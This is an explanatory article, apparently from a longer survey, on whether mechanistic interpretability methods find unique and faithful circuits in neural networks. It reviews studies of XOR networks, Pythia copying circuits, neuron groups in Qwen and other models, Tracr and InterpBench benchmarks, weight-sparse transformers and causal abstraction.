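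Méloux and colleagues tried two search strategies. One of them, "where-then-what", finds a circuit first and then works out what its parts compute, which is roughly how Wang and colleagues studied the IOI circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

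In the "what-then-where" approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. The researcher checks each location by swapping activations between inputs, as in MIB's test for the carried 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match their steps to the network's neurons with perfect scores. Both algorithms had such matches, so even this causal test could not show which one the network was using.

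These counts overstate the variety of explanations. Two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, and two interpretations may differ only in the gate assigned to one neuron. But extra connections can't explain why two different algorithms both fit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much in these experiments, because sparsity did not single one out.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. But networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these toy networks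 how many explanations a language model would have.

In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The 85 XOR circuits had only passed a test of sufficiency, and stricter tests might reject many of them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, describes stricter tests on a toy network with four test inputs. Several circuits had perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Two more tests patched everything outside the circuit, one to check that restoring the rest of the network did not bring the behaviour back, and the other to check that corrupting the rest of the network did not destroy it. A single set of neurons scored highest on both. This narrowed the choice, but several circuits with those same neurons and different connections still tied on all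 four tests.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their pattern-copying task, the model saw five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and had to produce the target.

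The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and drew three samples of words for each. They then ran ACDC with resample ablation on every sample, which produced 75 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Two circuits of 100 connections with that overlap would share 54. But circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. Someone who compared just one circuit per band might have missed this and concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different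 mechanisms.

The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own.

| Model | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

One sizeable difference doesn't show in these averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' connections. This explains the asymmetry but doesn't show whether rare words need any of the extra connections. When the researchers repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed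 in four of the five models, which suggests that it isn't a general effect of word frequency.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for connections the circuits shared. The connections found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M parameters. This second set is good evidence that the circuits share a computation. It contains many of the attention heads that carry out the copying mechanism Elhage and colleagues found in 2021.

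They also report that the connections specific to one band helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. This result is hard to interpret because the reported gain in every model equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The experiment probably added back everything outside the strict core. If so, it is another test of whether whole circuits transfer between bands and provides little evidence about the connections unique to one band.

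Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and the rate was about the same when both prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where copying worked best, in the last quarter of each model, by which point the model may already have found the answer. The experiment shows that the model represents its answers in a common format, but not that it reached them in the same way.

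The circuits may still be slightly specialised. Under resample ablation, they did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation method, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left models with 410M or more parameters near zero accuracy, where an advantage could hardly appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant.

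### Would the method notice a real difference?

If every circuit transfers to every condition, the test may be unable to detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy what followed it. After the other cue, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

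Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers established this double dissociation before they searched for any circuits.

They then ran the same circuit search on the six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes, and adding the components specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss subtler differences in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms could share most of their parts.

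### Scoring components or connections

ACDC chooses individual connections, but many studies score circuits by component. Suppose component A sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only A's connection to B. If we score by connection, B receives A's normal signal and the other 49 receive a replacement. If we score by component, all 50 receive the normal signal, even though ACDC removed 49 of those connections.

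Scoring the strict core by component instead of connection raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model has 408 attention heads and MLPs, joined by about 80,600 connections. Its circuits average roughly 2,250 connections, with about 600 in the strict core. Those 600 can easily start from a large share of the 408 components, and keeping everything those components send out restores much of the original network.

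Scoring by component is reasonable for a claim that certain heads matter, but a claim about how information moves between them has to be scored by connection. Miller and colleagues cut the connections missing from the published diagram of the IOI circuit and found that the two scores can differ a lot.

More sets can also pass the test when the units are connections rather than whole components. Pythia-1.4B has about 200 times as many connections as components, so a search has far more opportunities to replace one connection with another. Two circuits can contain nearly the same heads and still share few connections.

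### The Scar and Simba neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In one demonstration, the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire had found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in an attribution graph, which maps how strongly components appear to influence each other on a particular prompt. Removing the group made the model answer "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

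This causal experiment has a sensible control, and it shows that the group matters. It doesn't show whether the model needed all 18 neurons, or whether a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026) investigated these questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets (counting the empty one), so Yavuz could test them all. The neurons were numbers inside the MLPs, the same kind that Arora and colleagues used for their small circuits, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

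Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, he selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them reduced the logit difference between the options. Zeroing all 12 reduced it by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group also passed other checks. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

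The effect of zeroing these neurons does not show that they help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the margin stayed the same. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation between questions of only 0.12. Zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model relied on for every question, so the random control and the tests on new questions could not reveal that the signal was not specific to Paris. The neurons might still carry information that all the questions share, such as their format, because swapping activations between similar questions would leave it intact.

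**Two-step questions.** In a second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two facts, like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model presumably has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba". He tested each model only on questions it could already answer and whose two facts it could also answer separately.

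| Model | Questions used | Answer flipped by all 12 neurons | Of those, flipped by either of two separate subsets | Smallest subset that flipped an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. So the full group was rarely necessary. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

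These neurons were much more specific than those in the capital-city study. Groups selected for one question had similar effects on rephrasings of it but little effect on other questions. However, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin by about 85% to 92%, so the neurons did not encode only the intermediate answer, and part of the effect came from disrupting the original answer.

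Patching either subset was enough to change the answer, so the untouched neurons did not compensate. The separate subsets are therefore not backups for each other, unlike the cash register's scanner and keypad.

The number of separate subsets also depends on how confident the model was before patching. Suppose that patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will flip the answer, so two groups of five can do it with no neuron in common. If the margin is 3, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among the questions that the full group could flip, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so this comparison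 is exploratory.

The study has other limitations. Yavuz is its only author, the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and each question had only one random control group. He identified the separate subsets from the logits, without checking what the model would write. He did check the written answers for four subsets on the *Lion King* question in Qwen, but all four shared the same two neurons. He chose the 12 candidates mostly for their individual effects, so he may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute that result.

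### Three ways to read the evidence

When several sets of components pass the same test, there may be no single essential set, the sets may share an essential core, or researchers may have divided the network into the wrong units. The difference matters for monitoring because watching one of two circuits may be enough if both partly describe the same route, but not if they are alternative routes.

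Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Yavuz, found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was indispensable. But finding several sufficient circuits doesn't establish that the intact model has several working ways to do the task. In the copying task, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, or one prompt in 225. None of the circuits therefore had a complete substitute elsewhere in the network, at least under resample ablation.

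Smaller alternative routes within a circuit are still possible, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out. One could compare two circuits by removing from the full model the connections found only in the first, separately removing those found only in the second, and then removing both sets together. If the behaviour survives each separate removal but fails after the joint one, the model has two routes. If it survives all three, the differences between the circuits probably arose by chance in the search. If it fails after either removal alone, the model needs connections that one of the circuits seemed not to need, and running that circuit in isolation gave a misleading result.

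The copying results give some support to the reading that a shared core is essential, but neither core is clearly both necessary and sufficient. The strict core appears in the circuits for all five conditions but performs badly by itself in the larger models. The majority core performs well, but some of its connections are missing from one or two of the five circuits, which also work. Mackie's INUS condition may describe such connections better than "essential" does.

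The core could also be partly a product of ACDC. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size, the overlap between these circuits and ACDC's ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. The case for an essential core would be stronger if the same connections kept appearing as researchers added samples, prompts and search methods, and if removing those connections from the full model broke the behaviour while removing the others did not.

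Different sets of neurons may pass the same test because single neurons are the wrong unit of description. If the signal that matters is a combination of many neurons' activations, two researchers could list different neurons that contribute to it, but they might agree if they listed combinations instead. In Yavuz's two-step questions, adding up the effects of single neurons explained most of the variation between subsets, as one would expect if later layers mainly respond to a weighted sum. A direct test would be to change the individual neurons' activations while holding that sum constant. If the network's answer stays the same across many such changes, the sum is a better unit than the neurons.

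Cammarata, by contrast, argues that neurons are already good units. In a preliminary audit, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he describes his essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper still to come. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he also worries that understanding part of what each neuron does may not reveal what neurons do in combination. A neuron can have a clear meaning and still be only one of many that contribute to an answer, so even a successful audit would not show which neurons are essential.

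Researchers could compare units by repeating the same search with neurons, features and connections. If circuits with different connections contain the same features, much of the apparent variety came from the choice of unit. Features may vary just as much, and Bayat Makou and colleagues list this as an open question. The right unit could also be finer than the ones they used. They made a single decision about each connection for all positions in the text, so two circuits could use the same connection at different positions and still count as sharing it.

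## Do the tests find the right answer where it is already known?

When two sets of components in a trained language model pass the same test, nobody can look up which set the model uses. But researchers can run the same kinds of test on a system whose workings they already know. If a method gives the wrong answer there, they have less reason to trust it on a system they don't understand.

### A microprocessor that runs video games

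Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed a nearly identical chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, and written a simulation that tracks the state of each. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they studied only how the chip starts each one.

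"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Someone who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

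Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Presumably a game still starts without a transistor if starting up doesn't use the affected operation, so a fourth game, or a later stage of the same game, could give a different result. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program in memory, which the lesions didn't change.

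The lesions correctly showed that the chip needed those transistors to start Donkey Kong. It would be a mistake to infer from tests of only three behaviours that a transistor is specific to one of them, and then to treat producing that behaviour as its role.

Measurements of activity were also misleading. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none is directly involved in setting it. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the matches revealed little about how the chip processes information.

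Jonas and Kording think, however, that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the experiment had isolated a single function, perhaps by making the chip do the same arithmetic operation at every step. They consider this extremely difficult in a brain. It is easier in a language model, because the researcher writes the prompts and can vary one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues did this when they scrambled the name signal and the position signal separately.

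They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. A processor runs every program on the same general-purpose circuits, but a language model's abilities are stored in its weights, so some of its components may be more specialised than any transistor.

### Building networks around a known mechanism

Researchers can also build a transformer around a mechanism of their choice. *Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler behind the two synthetic circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests. The compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. The paper compares the usual situation in interpretability to developing a microscope lens without any familiar object to look at. It also concedes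 that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own place in the activation instead of sharing neurons with others, which makes the networks easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct the original program from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. A large share of its programs therefore differed from the originals but behaved the same, although some of the differences may have been trivial.

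In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained a new transformer to follow a Tracr model's program. They wanted networks with a known mechanism but more natural weights.

1. Assign each attention head and MLP in the Tracr model to a component in the same layer of the new transformer. Leave some of the new transformer's heads unassigned.
2. Pick two inputs, $b$ and $s$. Run both models on $b$, but give one assigned component, and its counterpart in the Tracr model, the activations they have on $s$.
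3. Penalise the new transformer if its output differs from the Tracr model's.
4. Give an unassigned component its activation from $s$ in the same way, and penalise the new transformer if its output is no longer the correct answer for $b$.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked step 4. The extra penalty is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\big)$$

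where $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, $V$ is an unassigned component, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output of the new transformer $M$ on $b$ when $V$ has its activation from $s$.

For example, suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the new network adds up the outputs of three components. The assigned component computes $3x + 2$, and the two unassigned ones compute $x$ and $-x$. On the input 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If the assigned component's activation is replaced with its activation on the input 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program requires. So the network passes step 3 even though the two unassigned components also respond to the input. Step 4 detects this, because replacing the activation of the component that computes $x$ with its activation on the input 4 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

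InterpBench contains 86 such models. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with three steps. One component of this circuit detects the repeated name, another suppresses it, and a third raises the scores of the remaining names. Each step takes up a whole layer, so the circuit is much easier to find than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

As with the Tracr circuits, the right answer can depend on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation on the trained networks, only components inside the circuits had an effect, but with zero ablation, other components did too. The training had ensured only that swapping an unassigned component's activation makes no difference, so the component could still supply a constant that the network needs. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but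 note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

### How well do the methods recover the built-in circuits?

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the models built from Tracr programs. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that trains a mask over components and one that trains a mask over connections. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

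ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference. ACDC clearly beat the component mask (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen component mask score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Conmy and colleagues had compared ACDC with the component mask mostly on published circuits and found no clear winner.

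EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap on the validation data gave the expected output. EAP depends on gradients at a single point, so its poor results may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. EAP came much closer to the best methods in MIB, where most of the models were trained normally, though MIB measures faithfulness rather than recovery of a known circuit.

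*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on the same 16 models and the simplified IOI model. It measured errors by the structural Hamming distance, the number of connections one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the recovered circuit into the true one. If the true circuit connects A to B and B to C, and a method reports A to B and A to C, the distance is 2.

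| Method | Average distance from the true circuit | Share of errors that were missed connections |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 72% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 75% |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 81% |

An average of three errors is hard to judge without knowing how large the circuits are, but the kind of error is more informative. At the thresholds Yin and colleagues used, all three methods missed true connections more often than they added false ones. So if a connection is missing from a recovered circuit, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

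Yin and colleagues propose CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations without intervening on the model. It uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest relationships. It does about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates causal effects. This is surprising because regression can link components that don't affect each other. In a cash register, for example, it might link the beeper to the total because both depend on what the cashier scans.

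InterpBench may contain few components that vary with the input without affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues note that their extra penalty makes the unassigned components constant across the task's inputs. If only the circuit's components vary, correlation is a good guide to causation. A language model carries out many tasks at once, and many of its components will vary without affecting the answer in question. InterpBench therefore can't show whether such components would mislead a method.

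A method can also describe a known network incorrectly while predicting its behaviour well. *Circuit tracing* explains a model's answer to a particular prompt, often with cross-layer transcoders. These are small networks that learn to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from sparse features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. For example, if A influences B and B influences C, the explanation might show A influencing C directly. It would match the model's behaviour but be wrong about the effect of intervening on B.

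### Does success there carry over to ordinary models?

Gupta and colleagues present InterpBench as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, purpose-built network won't give faithful results in a leading language model. EAP gives reason to doubt this, because a method can fail on purpose-built networks for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary ones.

Success is harder still to generalise because the models are very small and each performs only one algorithmic task. Mueller and colleagues, who built MIB, describe the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. The training also removes some difficulties found in language models. If a backup component restored the normal output whenever an assigned component received another input's activation, the output would differ from the Tracr model's, and step 3 would penalise the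 difference. InterpBench models are therefore unlikely to contain the kind of self-repair found in the IOI circuit.

Gupta and colleagues have evidence that their InterpBench models are more realistic than Tracr's. In one model they examined, the weights had a similar distribution to those of a network trained normally on the same task. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and removed the components it rejected. After the removal, the InterpBench models' accuracy correlated more closely with that of normally trained networks than the Tracr models' accuracy did. But the normally trained networks learned the same toy tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how a method would perform on a language model.

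Results can differ considerably between pretrained and artificial models. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by automated methods, faithfulness under resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs in pretrained models and 8.7% in the artificial InterpBench models. The tasks and models differed in many ways, so artificiality may not be the only cause.

Published circuits come from models trained in the ordinary way, but nobody knows whether the circuits are correct. Gupta and colleagues point out that the IOI circuit isn't completely faithful, so it may not be the one the model uses. If a new method disagrees with it, either could be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when both results came from similar patching experiments, because they may share the same mistakes.

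Some published circuits also reproduce the full model's answers much more often than others. When Geng and colleagues tested the reference circuits under resampling, the InterpBench circuits gave the full model's answer on at least 97% of new prompts, the IOI circuit on 99%, and the docstring circuit on only 34%. Three of the four automated methods found circuits of the same size as the docstring circuit that did slightly better on average, so scoring those methods by how closely they matched the published circuit would have penalised them for improving on it.

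The IOI circuit's 99% doesn't prove the circuit is correct either, because it failed Wang and colleagues' hardest completeness test. Built-in circuits are better for checking whether a method finds the right components, while published circuits are better for checking whether it runs into problems on ordinary models. Doing well on both is stronger evidence for a method than doing well on only one.

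### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model whose mechanisms are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Unlike with a Tracr model, nobody knows the mechanisms in advance, but each neuron has so few connections that a person may be able to trace them all.

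Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token on a typical prompt. The units were very small, such as single neurons and single numbers within an attention head, and they fixed each excluded unit at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

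The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model produces.

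Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary. The circuits were sufficient because they could still do the tasks with every other unit held at its average. But the search had required this, so passing the test adds little evidence. To test necessity, the researchers removed the circuit from the full model and left everything else intact, which severely harmed performance. This is better evidence because the search had not selected for it, but it still doesn't show that the units do the same thing in the full model as in the isolated circuit.

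The best evidence comes from predictions about the full, unpruned model. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both kinds of input produced the expected errors. For long lists, the errors occurred in the full model and tracked the strength of the signal.

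Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. Dense models might use a similar mechanism, but long lists could also be hard for models that count brackets in some other way. The link between the errors and the signal's strength is more specific evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "by no means maximally faithful". In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they replaced an excluded unit with values it took elsewhere in the training data rather than its average. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

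They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary. The change may have worked through a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

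*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models passed its two checks, a far larger share than in dense models. This supports the idea that sparse training makes a model easier to read, but it doesn't establish that a circuit extracted from the model is the right one.

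### Interpretable but unfaithful

A simple way to test the extraction method is to check whether it finds a circuit that shouldn't exist. Drori (2026) ran this kind of test in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, after reproducing the main results of Gao and colleagues in small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable.

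In the normal version of one task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the right answers to nonsensical ones, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed about 10 units for a similar loss. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 units is still small for a task that the model has no reason to have learned.

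A reader's comment under the post suggests how this can happen. Many components in a large network have effects that normally cancel out, so the search has a lot of freedom to change an answer's score by choosing which ones to remove. If four components contribute +3, −3, +2 and −2, together they add nothing to the score in the full network, but a circuit containing only the first adds 3.

A necessity test would probably reject the nonsense circuit, because removing it from the full model can't destroy an ability that the model doesn't have. But Drori also found problems with circuits for real tasks, and a necessity test could more easily miss those problems.

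In the full model, one head finds the name by attending strongly to it. In the circuit for choosing a pronoun, the same head attends equally to every token. It still retrieves the name because the circuit keeps only signals that are strong at names and weak elsewhere. The circuit gives the right answer but omits the head's selective attention, which is an important part of how the full model finds the name.

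Some units behaved differently in the full model and the pruned circuit. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labelling these units by their activity in the circuit would misdescribe the full model.

**New prompts.** Drori pruned a model on a version of IOI with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". The two people in these prompts were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. To tell these rules apart, he tested prompts in which both people had the same gender. The full model still answered 81% of these correctly. He ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs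 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on the new prompts, so they had found the rule that the full model wasn't using.

The LayerNorm rescaling that contributes to self-repair can also help a pruned circuit by magnifying the few units that remain. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Fixing the scale made circuits from one larger model generalise better to the new prompts, but circuits from a smaller model generalised worse.

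These results may not apply fully to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 units. He also used different models and tasks. He regards the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training models with sparse weights.

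Drori also ablated each unit in the full model and checked whether the 20 that mattered most were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined did badly. He didn't treat this as proof that the circuits were wrong, because he suspected that many of the missing units were permissive and only kept activations within their normal range. He suggests that future work find a better measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

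## What else could serve as an independent standard?

Networks with known mechanisms can expose a bad search method, but they can't confirm a particular circuit in an ordinary language model. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several standards that might. An independent standard must meet the three requirements set out at the start: the researcher fixes it before the search, it doesn't reuse the search's own score, and the result can fail it.

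### Stating the algorithm first

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm, whereas most circuit searches start from the network and look for parts that matter. To use causal abstraction, a researcher writes down the steps the network supposedly follows, proposes where the network stores each intermediate result, and works out what should happen if one of those results changed. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed this approach for neural networks since 2021, building on a formal definition that Beckers and Halpern published in 2019.

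MIB's test for the carried 1 in "17 + 25" works this way, since the researcher predicts that swapping in an activation from a sum with no carry will change the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they report the share of swaps that have the predicted result:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, M(b_i;\ z \leftarrow z(s_i)) = A(b_i;\ v \leftarrow v(s_i)) \,\big]$$

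Here $M$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $b_i$ the prompt being run and $s_i$ the prompt that supplies the new value. The variable is $v$, and $z$ is the part of the activation that supposedly holds it. The test is more specific than an ablation because the researcher must predict a particular wrong answer, not just a drop in performance.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. If a component encodes only the carried 1, replacing its activation on "17 + 25" with its activation on "28 + 36", which also carries a 1, should leave the answer at 42. The researcher makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits, including arbitrary ones for components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, and measures how much performance remains.

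Palumbo and colleagues object that both approaches compare final outputs and tend not to directly check whether the intermediate steps match. They propose translating the network's activations after each step into the terms of the explanation and comparing them with the explanation's result for that step. They would also replace parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the explanation and see whether the output changes. Both checks apply to single steps and also to every sequence of steps from the beginning, since small errors accumulate over a sequence. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right on only about 60% of inputs.

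Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that its later layers in effect try different combinations of true and false for the variables. Researchers can set the permitted error rate before such a test, but here the same checks had guided the search for the explanation, so they were not fully independent of it.

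### When any algorithm fits

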